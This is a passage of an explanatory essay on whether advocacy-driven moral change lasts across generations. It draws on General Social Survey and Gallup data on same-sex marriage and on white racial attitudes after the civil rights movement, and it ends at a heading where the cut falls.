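# Does moral change won by advocacy last across generations?

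## How moral attitudes pass from one generation to the next

Moral attitudes are people's judgements about what is right or wrong and about whose interests count. They change over time, sometimes after advocacy, which is an organised effort to change what others think is right or wrong. Examples include the campaigns against slavery, for women's votes, against alcohol and against cruelty to animals. Some of the changes that campaigns won outlasted everyone who took part, while others faded within a generation.

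It is hard to establish which outcome a campaign had, partly because researchers began measuring attitudes so late. The General Social Survey (GSS), one of the main records of American attitudes, started in 1972, so it now spans roughly two generations. Its interviewers ask a new sample of adults many of the same questions every year or two. Historians have to infer much older attitudes from petitions, votes, laws and sermons.

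The other obstacle is that nobody can observe how attitudes would have changed without a campaign. Persistence is the share of an attitude change that remains after a stated time, compared with what would have happened without the campaign. Suppose a campaign raises support for a reform from 30 to 50 per cent, when support would otherwise have stayed at 30. Forty years later support is 60 per cent, but it would have reached 55 per cent without the campaign. The campaign's remaining effect is 5 of the original 20 points, so its persistence is 25 per cent, even though the reform is more popular than ever.

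A claim that a moral change lasted therefore has to pass four tests:

1. The attitude is still above its old level.
2. People raised after the campaign hold it.
3. Advocacy helped to cause the change.
4. The change would not have come anyway.

Support for a moral view can stay above its old level for decades simply because the people who changed their minds are still alive, so the views of people raised later matter. Whether a campaign changed people's minds is also a separate question from whether they would have changed anyway. A campaign may have persuaded people who would have come to the same view ten years later without it, as schooling spread or incomes rose. This second question is about contingency, the degree to which a change depended on particular actions and might not have happened without them.

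All four tests concern attitudes, but a campaign can also leave behind changes in behaviour, laws and organisations, which can last or fade at different rates. In 1973 marijuana was illegal everywhere in the United States, yet half of the Americans born in 1954 already wanted to legalise it. A law can also long outlast the public feeling that got it passed, because repeal takes effort and few people care enough to try.

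### Changed minds and changed populations

A cohort is all the people born in the same period. Public opinion can move because living people change their minds, which is intracohort change, or because older cohorts die and younger ones with different views enter adulthood, which is cohort replacement. The idea of cohort replacement goes back to the sociologist Karl Mannheim and the demographer Norman Ryder. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, summarise Mannheim's view as being that each cohort acquires its values early in life and keeps them until death. Ryder added that a society can change massively in this way even if no individual in it changes.

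American opinion on banning communist books changed almost entirely because younger generations replaced older ones. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, 42 per cent of Americans in 1972 wanted to ban the books from public libraries, including 55 per cent of those born before 1928 but only 25 per cent of those aged 26 or younger. By 2019 about a quarter of Americans favoured a ban, though views within each cohort had barely changed. Over the same period, people born before 1928 fell from 49 per cent of respondents to none.

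Most questions show a mixture, and the sociologist Glen Firebaugh devised a simple method in 1989 for dividing it up. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, set out the steps. The researcher pools all the surveys and runs a regression, a statistical fit that estimates how the answer varies with the year of the interview and with the respondent's year of birth, each with the other held fixed. Then:

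total change ≈ (survey-year coefficient × years elapsed) + (birth-year coefficient × change in mean birth year)

In a hypothetical example, support for a reform rises by 0.5 percentage points per calendar year among people with the same birth year, and people interviewed in the same year are 0.3 points more supportive for each year later they were born. Over 20 years of surveys, the mean birth year of adults moves forward by only 15 years because the population ages. Change within cohorts then contributes 0.5 × 20 = 10 points and cohort replacement contributes 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points, for a total of 14.5. Kranjac and Wagmiller applied the method to American acceptance of same-sex relationships and attributed 58 per cent of the rise since 1973 to change within cohorts and 37 per cent to replacement.

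The two parts may not add up exactly to the total change, because the method fits straight lines to change that may not have been linear. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, thinks theory predicts nonlinear change under fairly general conditions and would use a linear model "with caution, if at all".

A deeper limit is that survey data alone cannot fully separate the effects of growing older (age), of events that move people of all ages at the same time (period) and of being born in a particular year (cohort). This is because a person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. Fosse and Winship show that if one set of yearly effects fits the data, adding any number to the age and cohort effects and subtracting the same number from the period effect produces another set that fits equally well.

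Two explanations fit the invented example equally well. In the first, ageing has no effect, events raise everyone's support by 0.5 points a year, and each later birth year adds 0.3 points. In the second, events raise everyone's support by 0.8 points a year, people lose 0.3 points with each year of age, and there are no lasting differences between cohorts. If events stop raising support, it keeps rising under the first explanation as later cohorts replace earlier ones, but it stalls under the second because young people are more supportive only while they are young.

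Following the same people in a panel study does not separate the effects of ageing from those of the historical period, because people age as the calendar advances. Fosse and Winship argue that researchers can narrow the range of answers by adding assumptions from theory, for instance about the sign or size of an ageing effect, and that they can estimate how the effects depart from a straight line without such assumptions. By itself, the decomposition only separates change due to people revising their views from change due to a different mix of people in the population.

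### How much adults change their minds

If adults hardly ever changed their views, a campaign's lasting effect would depend almost entirely on the young people it reached. Studies disagree about how often adults change their views, partly because they use different methods.

Hout examined 283 GSS variables, covering every suitable question asked at least four times over at least twenty years between 1972 and 2018. He classed answers as liberal or conservative by whether self-described liberals or conservatives tended to give them. Within cohorts, 51 per cent of the 224 opinion items moved in a liberal direction and 11 per cent in a conservative one. The liberal figure falls to 48 per cent when behaviours and identities are included. Differences between cohorts were larger, with the youngest cohorts more liberal than the oldest on 62 per cent of the opinion items and more conservative on 5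 per cent. The cohort component exceeded the period component for 195 of the 283 variables.

The averages combine attitudes that changed in very different ways. In the early 1970s, 62 per cent of Americans born before 1915 thought premarital sex always wrong, while 51 per cent of those born in 1954 thought it not wrong at all. Neither group shifted much afterwards, and later cohorts adopted the view of the 1954 cohort. The share who called extramarital sex always wrong rose from 69 per cent in 1976 to 84 per cent in 2018. Attitudes to abortion, after half a century of organised campaigning on both sides, ranked 237th of the 283 variables for total change.

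Change within cohorts can also reverse. In *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, the sociologist James A. Davis called this kind of change "weather" and the slow effect of cohort replacement "climate". Across 42 GSS items, he found that cohorts became more conservative in the late 1970s and partly returned to liberal views in the 1980s, while replacement pushed almost every item slightly in a liberal direction throughout. Among people who were in their early twenties in 1972–74, 72 per cent would have let a communist speak in public. Five years later the figure for the same cohort was 68 per cent, and in the early 1980s the share recovered.

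Davis also predicted that the shift toward liberal views would slow, because Americans born after the Second World War were not consistently more liberal than those born just before them. He was right about premarital sex and marijuana, where cohorts born after the baby boom added little to the shift. But across the whole range of questions, Hout found thirty years later that new cohorts were still more liberal than older ones.

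Repeated surveys follow cohorts but question new respondents each time, so finding out whether individuals change requires interviewing the same people again. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014 in which interviewers questioned the same adults three times over four years. They compared two explanations for changed answers. In the active updating model, a person adopts a new position and keeps it until something else changes it. The settled dispositions model treats the change as a temporary departure from a baseline formed early in life, to which the person later returns.

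The accounts lead to different forecasts of the third interview. If people update, the second answer is the best guide to the third and the first answer adds nothing. If they return to a baseline, both earlier answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated, for each of 183 items, the equation

expected third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

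where β measures how predictable people's answers are overall. A φ of 0.5 is what settled dispositions would produce, and values nearer 1 point to updating. Most estimates lay between 0.5 and 0.6, and for 75 items, about 40 per cent, there was no evidence of updating at all.

One survey question was whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all those changes had been noise, about 129 of the 257 would have repeated their new answer at the third interview by chance, but 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, under 1 per cent of the sample, who changed their minds lastingly. Most questions showed a similar rate over two years. If 1 per cent of people changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would shift by nearly 20 percentage points in forty years.

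Attitudes to gender, family, race and civil liberties were among the most settled, which suggests that people form them before 18, the minimum age for the survey. Changes in public behaviour, such as joining a party or going to church, were more likely to last than changes in private opinion. Kiley and Vaisey think social ties and institutions help such changes last. Opinion on gay rights was the main exception among moral attitudes, with clear signs that people changed their minds during years of intense public argument.

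Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler's *Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (2007) used 25 GSS surveys from 1972 to 2004 to compare cohorts at ages 18 to 39 with cohorts at 60 and over, on attitudes to historically subordinate groups, civil liberties and privacy. Attitudes changed in both, but the older cohorts frequently changed more, and usually towards tolerance. This seems hard to reconcile with the idea that people's dispositions are settled. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) pointed out that many in the older cohorts had started with far more conservative views, which may partly explain why they changed more. It also noted that both age groups became more conservative on premarital sex and divorce.

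The findings conflict most clearly on marijuana. Kiley and Vaisey saw little lasting change in individuals and concluded that recent change had come mainly through cohort replacement. But Hout reports that support for legalisation rose from 17 per cent in 1987 to 67 per cent in 2018, and that in any given year people born after the 1950s differ little in their support from those born in 1954. Replacement alone cannot explain so large a rise when the cohorts are so similar. The Economist also reports that marijuana and gay marriage were the two of its eight questions on which people changing their minds contributed more than replacement.

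The most likely explanation is that the panel equation misses uniform change. If everyone's answers move one step in the same direction, the constant absorbs the move, which does not affect φ. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this limit, which is serious here because a successful campaign might cause such a uniform shift. Random error in the answers also pulls φ towards 0.5. Four years may also be too short to detect change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that longer panels have found attitudes changing after major life transitions.

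Researchers also disagree about the role of age. Among the 108 items with some sign of updating, Kiley and Vaisey found a consistent age difference for only 22. Younger respondents updated more on most of those, but older respondents updated more on eight. Earlier, Davis tested 123 shifts for differences in pace between cohorts and found one reliable case.

On balance, individuals seldom change their moral views substantially after early adulthood, but whole cohorts can drift together when a subject is prominent, and can drift back. Persuading adults gets quick results, but these disappear as those adults die unless younger people adopt the view. A campaign that shapes children's views shows little effect in polls at first, but its effect on the adult population keeps growing for decades after the campaign ends.

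### Transmission

Transmission is the passing of attitudes from parents, schools, peers and institutions to the young. The GSS cannot show which of these sources passed on an attitude, because it surveys only people aged 18 and over. Two small models can at least show what must be true for an attitude to survive.

In the simpler model, a campaign creates a gap in views between a group it reached and a similar group it did not, and each new generation keeps a fraction r of the previous generation's gap. After n generations, the gap is its original size times r^n. With r = 0.5, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 10, then 5, then 2.5. With r = 0.9, it is still about 7 points after ten generations, or 250 to 300 years. A modest difference in how well a society passes on a view can therefore determine whether the effect mostly disappears within a lifetime or lasts for centuries.

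Convergence is the narrowing of a gap in attitudes between two groups, as happened between East and West Germans after reunification. After a campaign, attitudes can converge because the group it reached slides back or because the other group catches up. If the other group catches up for its own reasons, the persistence of the campaign's effect falls to zero, even though the attitude remains common in both groups. If it catches up by copying the first group, the campaign's influence has spread, and the gap understates that influence.

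The model of the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier looks inside r. Society has two types of people, i and j, and type i makes up a share q. Each parent has one child and tries to pass on his or her own type. For parents of type i this succeeds with probability d_i. If it fails, the child copies someone picked at random from society, who is of type i with probability q. So the child of a type-i parent becomes type i with probability

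d_i + (1 − d_i)q

The child of a type-j parent becomes type i only if the parents' teaching fails and the child then happens to copy a type-i person, which has probability (1 − d_j)q. Weighting the two kinds of family by their numbers gives the share of type i in the next generation:

q × [d_i + (1 − d_i)q] + (1 − q) × (1 − d_j)q

Multiplying out and subtracting the old share q leaves

change in q = q(1 − q)(d_i − d_j)

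Since q(1 − q) is positive whenever both types exist, whether a view's share grows or shrinks depends only on which parents teach more successfully. If 10 per cent of people hold a minority view, and parents who hold it succeed in teaching it 60 per cent of the time while majority parents succeed 40 per cent of the time, the minority share grows by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, to 11.8 per cent in one generation. If both groups succeed equally often, the share stays at 10 per cent, whatever their success rate. If minority parents succeed less often, it shrinks.

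Bisin and Verdier also let parents choose how much effort to put into passing on their views. Parents in a small minority know they can't rely on the rest of society to teach those views, so they have reason to put in more effort, which can keep the minority from disappearing. The growth formula still assumes that families are equal in size and that nobody converts in adulthood. It also assumes that children copy a random member of their own society, although a school or broadcaster may present one view far more often than that view's share of the population would suggest.

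Changing that last assumption connects the two models. If all parents pass on their view with the same probability d, and children whose parents fail to do so pick up type i with a fixed probability s, set by common schools and media, then the next generation's share is dq + (1 − d)s. The gap between two groups that share these schools and media but start with different values of q is multiplied by d each generation, so r equals d here. With d = 0.5 and s = 0.5, groups that start at 60 and 40 per cent go to 55 and 45, then to 52.5 and 47.5. If children copied only members of their own group, the gap would stay at 20 points. A campaign that changes s changes the share that both groups move towards, and the effect lasts for as long as schools and media keep s at its new level.

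## Same-sex marriage in the United States

Few American attitudes have changed as much or as quickly as opinion on same-sex marriage, though some of the change has reversed since 2023. When the polling company Gallup first asked about it in 1996, 27 per cent of adults thought same-sex marriages should be legally valid. Support reached 42 per cent in 2004 and passed half for the first time in 2011. It was 61 per cent in 2016, a year after the Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that every state must let same-sex couples marry. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that support peaked at 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023 and was 65 per cent in May 2026.

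*Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared changes in opinion on 483 General Social Survey questions to measure how unusual the rise in support for same-sex marriage was. On average, opinion shifted by 0.34 percentage points a year, while support for same-sex marriage grew by 1.76 points a year. Support rose from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 59.2 per cent in 2016, the largest total change of any question. The exact ranking depends on coding choices, such as counting neutral answers as disapproval.

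Gallup also asks whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, which measures moral attitudes more directly than a question about law does. The share who said yes rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022. It dropped to 64 per cent in 2023, stayed there through 2025 and was 62 per cent in 2026.

Most of the decline in support for same-sex marriage came from Republicans. The table combines the 2026 figures with those in Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S.* (2024) and *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025).

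| Favour legal same-sex marriage (%) | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 71 | 69 | 68 | 65 |
| Democrats | 87 | 83 | 88 | 87 |
| Independents | 73 | 74 | 76 | 67 |
| Republicans | 55 | 46 | 41 | 37 |

The 2026 poll had 1,001 respondents and a margin of error of 4 points (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026, *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years*). Chance could explain part of a six-point difference between two polls of that size. It is less likely to explain three straight years of decline, or an 18-point fall among Republicans. The drop among independents is less certain because it appeared in a single year. Some of the Republican fall could also come from people switching parties, although switching alone would not lower the national figure.

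### Converted adults and new cohorts

Kranjac and Wagmiller used an older GSS question, which asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are wrong. Among their 39,772 respondents, the share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. They decomposed the whole rise and also divided it into three periods, the last of which covers the years when states began to legalise same-sex marriage, starting with Massachusetts.

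| Period | Total change (points) | Within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

As usual with this method, the parts add up only roughly to the total change. Overall opinion barely changed before 1991 because, as more accepting cohorts replaced less accepting ones, people already in the adult population became less accepting. After 1991 both cohort replacement and change within cohorts increased acceptance, and from 2002 change within cohorts contributed more than twice as much as replacement.

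Kranjac and Wagmiller say that, within cohorts, people at first became less accepting as they aged. Rosenfeld's charts of the same question suggest that events caused this decline. The Silent Generation, baby boomers and Generation X all started becoming more accepting around 1992, when they were on average about 60, 40 and 20 years old. All three kept ageing after 1992, so ageing cannot explain why the trend reversed.

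Keleher and Smith (2008), in *Explaining the Growing Support for Gay and Lesbian Equality Since 1990*, also found no sign that people turn against gay relationships as they age. Among Americans born between 1965 and 1973, the share who called such relationships always wrong fell from 71 per cent in 1991 to just over 50 per cent in 2000. To estimate the effect of younger cohorts replacing older ones, Keleher and Smith reweighted the 2004 survey to give each cohort its 1991 share of the population. The share of all respondents who answered "always wrong" fell from 75 per cent in 1991 to 57 per cent in 2004. With the 1991 mix of cohorts, it would have fallen only to about 62 per cent, so replacement accounted for about 5 of the 18 points.

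Opinion on same-sex marriage followed a similar pattern. In *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*, Baunach (2011) attributed about a third of the change to younger cohorts replacing older ones and two-thirds to change within cohorts. The studies cover different years and questions, but they all find that most of the change came from adults who changed their minds.

The rise in acceptance that came from younger cohorts replacing older ones also had causes outside the gay rights movement. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, the estimated effect of this replacement for the whole period shrank by 46 per cent. Some of the greater acceptance among younger cohorts is therefore associated with their being better educated and less religious. Gay rights campaigners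 did not cause the growth in college attendance, so acceptance would probably have risen somewhat without their efforts.

Religion is harder to treat as a separate cause, because conflict over gay rights affected it too. Cox, Grace and Shields (2026) report in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?* that about a third of millennials raised in religious households left their childhood church over its treatment of gay and lesbian people.

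### What advocacy contributed

The share of Americans who said gay sex was always wrong fell abruptly, from 77.4 per cent in 1991 to 66.1 per cent in 1993. Rosenfeld connects the fall with Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. Clinton promised to end the ban on gay people serving in the military, and in his televised speech accepting the Democratic nomination he included gay people in a common American "us". Rosenfeld argues that until then, political and religious leaders had been uniformly hostile, and most Americans knew no openly gay people whose lives might have contradicted those leaders.

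Rosenfeld acknowledges that the evidence for Clinton's influence is mainly the timing. In 1996, Clinton signed a law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, yet opinion kept moving towards acceptance. His support may have helped start the change, but something else must have sustained it.

Rosenfeld's other explanation is that gay people came out to those around them. In *Newsweek* surveys, the share of Americans who said they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance rose from 22.6 per cent in 1985 to 67.0 per cent in 2008. In his statistical model, which adjusts for party, region, generation and other factors, having such a friend raises a person's chance of supporting same-sex marriage from, for example, 35 to 53 per cent. However, gay people may have come out mainly to friends who already seemed sympathetic, in which case having a friend known to be gay would partly be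 a result of tolerance.

Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, surveyed the same 1,378 adults in 2008, 2014 and 2016. They compared each person's answers with their earlier ones, so fixed differences between people, such as upbringing, can't explain the results. People who went from having no known gay friends or relatives to having some became over 20 points more likely to support full marriage rights. Support also grew among people who went to church less often or gained more education. Contact with gay people contributed most to the growth in support, because it had a strong effect and became more common over the eight years.

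People may have become more tolerant first, and their gay friends may then have come out to them. When Lee and Mutz fitted a model that allowed for influence in both directions, contact with gay people still appeared to change opinion. But their main variables together accounted for only about 4 points of the 13-point rise in support for full marriage rights.

The other 9 points could have come from anything that moved the whole country at once, such as a national campaign, popular television or speeches by politicians. The model, like Kiley and Vaisey's equation, cannot identify the cause of such uniform change. The study is therefore good evidence that contact had an effect, but it cannot show how much organised persuasion contributed.

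Coming out was only partly advocacy. Millions of people decided privately to tell their families and friends, though organised campaigning encouraged some of them. Rosenfeld traces part of the increase in coming out to the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s. Gay men whose partners were dying found that, without marriage, they could lack hospital visiting rights, inheritance rights and health cover. They organised to demand these rights, and many had to be open about their sexuality to raise money and lobby.

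Any effect of this mobilisation on general opinion was slow to appear. The share of Americans calling gay sex always wrong was 74 per cent in 1980 and 77 per cent in 1988. From around 1995, most Americans had a gay friend or acquaintance, some 17 years before half supported same-sex marriage. In *The Path to Gay Rights* (2019), which Kranjac and Wagmiller cite, Jeremiah Garretson also credits activism and coming out with changing public opinion. Kranjac and Wagmiller add that lesbian and gay characters became more prominent in popular television series such as *Roseanne* and *Friends*.

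The movement won with less money than its opponents. In the early 1990s the leading national groups opposed to gay rights had more than ten times the revenue of the leading gay rights groups, and in 2010 they still had about three times as much. Rosenfeld's account of Massachusetts suggests that campaigners relied on personal contact with legislators. After the state's highest court ordered the state to legalise same-sex marriage in 2003, opponents tried to overturn the decision through constitutional amendments. Campaigners introduced legislators to married same-sex couples from their own districts, and some of the legislators had never before spoken to an openly gay person. The amendments failed. This is fairly direct evidence that organised advocacy affected the law, though it concerns a few hundred politicians and not the general public.

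It is unclear whether legalisation itself changed public opinion. Kranjac and Wagmiller found that attitudes within cohorts changed faster after the first states legalised same-sex marriage. They also cite a study by Andrew Flores and Scott Barclay in which people living in states that legalised it were much more likely to become accepting than to become hostile. But other research they cite found that anti-gay sentiment grew among some residents of states that had not legalised it themselves before the federal ruling required them to. Lee and Mutz found no sign that people in states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage moved towards supporting it more than people elsewhere did. The faster change within cohorts may therefore show only that laws and opinion were changing at the same time.

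The timing of the legal victory depended a good deal on chance. In 2008 only two states allowed same-sex marriage, the movement had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row, and several scholars thought pressing for marriage would backfire. The Supreme Court decided *Obergefell* five to four, and Anthony Kennedy wrote the majority opinion. Kennedy was on the court because the Senate had rejected Robert Bork in 1987, and Rosenfeld has little doubt that Bork's vote would have reversed the result.

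The change in attitudes seems to have depended less on particular decisions than the ruling did, because rising education, declining religion and millions of people separately coming out also contributed to it. Advocacy probably made the change happen sooner and made it larger, but no study shows by how many years or percentage points.

### Who has turned since 2022

If most of the rise in support for same-sex marriage came from adults changing their minds, support could fall if they changed their minds again. The part that came from younger, more supportive generations replacing older ones should be slower to reverse. The decline in support since 2022 is an early test of this.

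Cohort replacement added 8.2 points to acceptance between 2002 and 2018 in Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures, or about half a point a year. At that pace, it should have added about 2 points between 2022 and 2026, but the share of Gallup respondents calling gay relations morally acceptable fell by 9 points. That implies a fall of about 11 points within cohorts in four years, compared with 4.6 points in the 18 years before 1991. The estimate is rough because it combines two surveys with different questions and Gallup's samples are small, but the decline within cohorts is clear.

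Downey's *Sexual morality* reached a similar conclusion from GSS data up to 2024. He modelled the share of Americans who say same-sex relations are always or almost always wrong, estimating separate effects for birth year and survey year. In his model, each later birth cohort is still less opposed than the one before. The survey-year effect, which had been lowering opposition since about 1990, has been raising it since 2020. On this evidence, acceptance has fallen recently because people already in the population changed their answers.

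The groups whose views changed most as support grew also seem prone to change back. Lee and Mutz found that between 2008 and 2016 Republicans moved towards supporting same-sex marriage faster than Democrats did, partly because Democrats had started out more supportive. Republicans have since moved back the furthest. The share who call gay relations morally acceptable has fallen from 56 per cent in 2022 to 35 per cent, which Gallup describes as similar to its level between 2005 and 2014.

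While support for same-sex marriage was growing, some people were moving the other way. Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage* describes a study that re-interviewed people first interviewed in 2006. Of those who had initially rejected a restrictive statement about marriage, and so presumably accepted gay marriage, 28 per cent later agreed with the statement. Some of these reversals were probably careless or uncertain answers, like those that Kiley and Vaisey found on most moral questions.

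The evidence about young people is more disputed. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V* (Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji, 2026) analysed tests of bias on seven topics, including sexuality, taken by 2.5 million Americans on a public website between 2021 and 2024. Respondents stated how strongly they preferred one group to another, such as straight people to gay people, and did a timed sorting task intended to measure more automatic associations. Bias had been falling since 2007, and the researchers' earlier models forecast that anti-gay bias would keep falling. Instead it rose, most strongly among conservatives. Younger respondents, whose biases had previously declined fastest, now showed larger increases than older ones.

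The people who took these tests were volunteers, although the researchers weighted the results to keep the mix of ages, education levels, politics and other characteristics constant. The reversal was also small compared with the earlier decline. Automatic anti-gay bias had fallen 65 per cent from its 2007 level by 2020, and at the end of 2024 it was still 61 per cent below the 2007 level.

Cox and colleagues argue that young Americans have not abandoned gay rights. They cite research in which men born in the 2000s held much the same views on same-sex marriage as men born in the 1980s, and were much more liberal than men of their parents' and grandparents' generations. In 2025 Gallup also found that younger adults were more supportive of same-sex marriage than older ones. These findings are compatible with those of Charlesworth and colleagues, because young people can become less accepting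 faster than their elders and still be more accepting overall. People's feelings about a group can also worsen without a similar change in their views on its legal rights.

If men born in the 2000s are no more supportive than men born in the 1980s, generational replacement will eventually raise support more slowly. For now, younger men are still replacing much older men who are less supportive. In 2024, Gallup expected support to start growing again at some point in the coming decades, provided that younger adults and new cohorts kept their higher support. The test data make it less certain than it seemed that they will.

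Party differences are clearer than age differences, but Gallup and Charlesworth and colleagues published separate breakdowns by age and by politics, so their figures do not show whether the decline is concentrated among, for example, younger or older Republicans.

Cox and colleagues suggest that people may think the movement has achieved enough. The share of Americans who said the country needed to do more for gay and lesbian equality dropped from half in 2020 to 39 per cent in 2025. That could explain why people are less enthusiastic about new measures, but not why fewer Republicans want existing marriages to be legal. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. Over the same years, the share of Republicans who accept changing one's gender fell from 22 to 5 per cent. Partisan argument led by politicians would fit both declines. Rosenfeld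 attributes a similar influence to Clinton in 1992, but in the opposite direction.

As expected, therefore, adults who were persuaded to support same-sex marriage can change back. Younger cohorts provide some protection against a reversal because they remain more accepting than the people they replace, but the arguments that sway older adults can sway them too.

In 2026, support for same-sex marriage was 38 points above its 1996 level, so 86 per cent of the 44-point rise to the peak remained. This does not measure how much of the campaign's effect has lasted, because nobody knows where opinion would be without the campaign. Same-sex marriage also remains legal. More than 800,000 same-sex couples were married by 2025, and that year the Supreme Court rejected a request to overturn *Obergefell*. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux report that legislators in at least 11 states have recently introduced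 measures calling for a ban on same-sex marriage, most of which made little progress.

Gallup's polling on same-sex marriage spans only thirty years, barely one generation, and many of the people who campaigned or changed their minds are still alive. The youngest adults in the 2026 poll were about seven when the Supreme Court decided *Obergefell*, so the poll includes nobody born since the ruling.

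## The American civil rights movement and white racial attitudes

Surveys of white Americans' racial attitudes began in the early 1940s, before the civil rights movement was at its height. They cover about three generations, whereas polling on same-sex marriage covers barely one. In the 1950s and 1960s, Black Americans and their allies used lawsuits, boycotts, marches and sit-ins to fight legal segregation and the rules that kept Black southerners from voting. Congress outlawed much of this discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

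### Principles and remedies

In 1942 only about a third of white Americans told the National Opinion Research Center that white and Black students should go to the same schools. In 1995, 96 per cent did. Gallup found that approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 94 per cent in 2021. Someone who was 18 when the Voting Rights Act passed was 74 in 2021, so most of the people who approved had become adults after the movement's main victories.

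Some respondents may have hidden their real views from interviewers, but the pressure to do so would itself be new, since most whites in the 1940s openly defended segregation.

Schuman, Steeh, Bobo and colleagues (1997), in *Racial Attitudes in America*, distinguish support for principles of equality from support for government action to put them into practice. The share of whites who wanted the federal government to make sure that Black and white children went to the same schools fell from just over 40 per cent in 1964 to about a quarter in 1978, while support for the principle of school integration kept rising. Affirmative action, which gives some preference to minorities and women in hiring and college admissions, was also unpopular. Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did local civil rights protest liberalize whites' racial attitudes?*, report that almost a third of white graduates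 and about a quarter of other whites supported it in surveys from 2006 to 2011.

A person can sincerely want integrated schools and still object to a federal order that buses children across a city. Another may endorse equality because it is easy to say, then oppose any policy that would require a sacrifice. It is hard to tell these people apart from their survey answers, and scholars have long disagreed about which kind is more common. The National Research Council's *America Becoming* (2001) quotes one view that Black Americans had become full members of the nation's "moral community", and an opposing view, from the sociologist Joe Feagin, that white racism is still the basic racial problem.

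### Comparing counties with and without protests

The survey trends do not show whether the movement caused them. In *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, Mazumder (2018) looked for the movement's effect by comparing places. If protests changed the minds of nearby whites, and they passed their new views on to their children, whites in the same places might still be more liberal decades later.

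Mazumder recorded whether the *New York Times* had reported any civil rights protest in each county between 1960 and 1965. About 9 per cent of counties had one, according to Pacific Standard's *Civil Rights Protests in the 1960s Changed Attitudes and Voting Patterns*. For each county, he averaged white respondents' answers to large national surveys from 2006 and from 2008 to 2011. He used a regression to compare counties within the same state, controlling for population, median income, the urban and Black shares of the population, and past Democratic vote, all measured in 1960 or earlier.

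Whites in the protest counties were about 2 percentage points more likely to support affirmative action and nearly 3 points more likely to call themselves Democrats. They also showed less racial resentment, which is roughly the belief that Black Americans' disadvantages are their own fault and that they ask for too much. Mazumder describes the differences in resentment and support for affirmative action as similar to the gap between the South and the Midwest. He found a little white flight from protest counties in the 1970s, but he thinks it was too little for the departure of hostile whites to explain the results.

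These results depend on the assumption that, after adjusting for the control variables, whites in protest counties would hold the same views today as whites in other counties if nobody had protested. Mazumder calls this assumption strong.

There is good reason to doubt that the protests caused the more liberal racial attitudes later found among white residents of the same counties. Students were central to the movement, and the best predictor of whether a southern city had sit-ins in spring 1960 was its number of Black college students. Biggs and colleagues estimated a 6 per cent chance that the *New York Times* had reported a protest in a county with 100 college students, and a 62 per cent chance for a county with 25,000. College graduates also hold more liberal views on race. A university town could therefore have had both protests in 1963 and liberal white residents in 2010, even if the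 protests changed nobody's mind.

Biggs and colleagues repeated the analysis, adding each county's share of college graduates in 1960, its number of students and several other characteristics. The table gives the estimated difference between protest counties and others.

| Outcome among whites, 2006–2011 | Mazumder's main controls | With education and other controls |
|---|---|---|
| Support for affirmative action | +2.0 points | +1.1 points |
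| Identification as a Democrat | +2.8 points | +1.6 points |
| Racial resentment (scale of 0 to 100) | −2.2 | −1.1 |

The estimates fell by about half, and none of the three remained statistically significant. Biggs and colleagues also measured protest by the number of events and the number of participants, which made nine combinations of outcome and measure. Only one was still significant, with whites expressing less racial resentment in counties that had more protest events. Going from zero to nine reported events lowered a county's average resentment by just over a quarter of the standard deviation across counties. The number of participants, which Biggs and colleagues consider a better measure, had no significant effect.

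Mazumder had argued that an omitted factor was unlikely to overturn his result, because it would have to explain more than twice as much of the variation in racial resentment as predictors such as income and urbanisation. But the share of graduates in 1960 explains over eight times as much as his five controls combined. A rise in that share from 5 to 15 per cent is associated with a 6-point rise in white support for affirmative action, three times the original estimate for protest. Most of this association remains after controlling for each respondent's own education. Liberal people may have moved to educated places, or educated neighbours may have influenced respondents' views.

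The re-analysis leaves open the possibility that local protest had an effect. Biggs and colleagues ran 486 versions of the affirmative action model, and the estimate was positive in all of them but never reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The margin of error around their main estimate runs from slightly below zero to about 2.5 points, so it includes both no effect and the effect Mazumder reported.

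Incomplete records of protest may also make a real effect harder to detect. In spring 1960, 64 southern counties had sit-ins, but the *New York Times* reported no civil rights protest in 20 of them during that period. If such omissions were random, some counties that had protests would be counted in the comparison group, making the two groups look more alike than they were.

### What a local comparison leaves out

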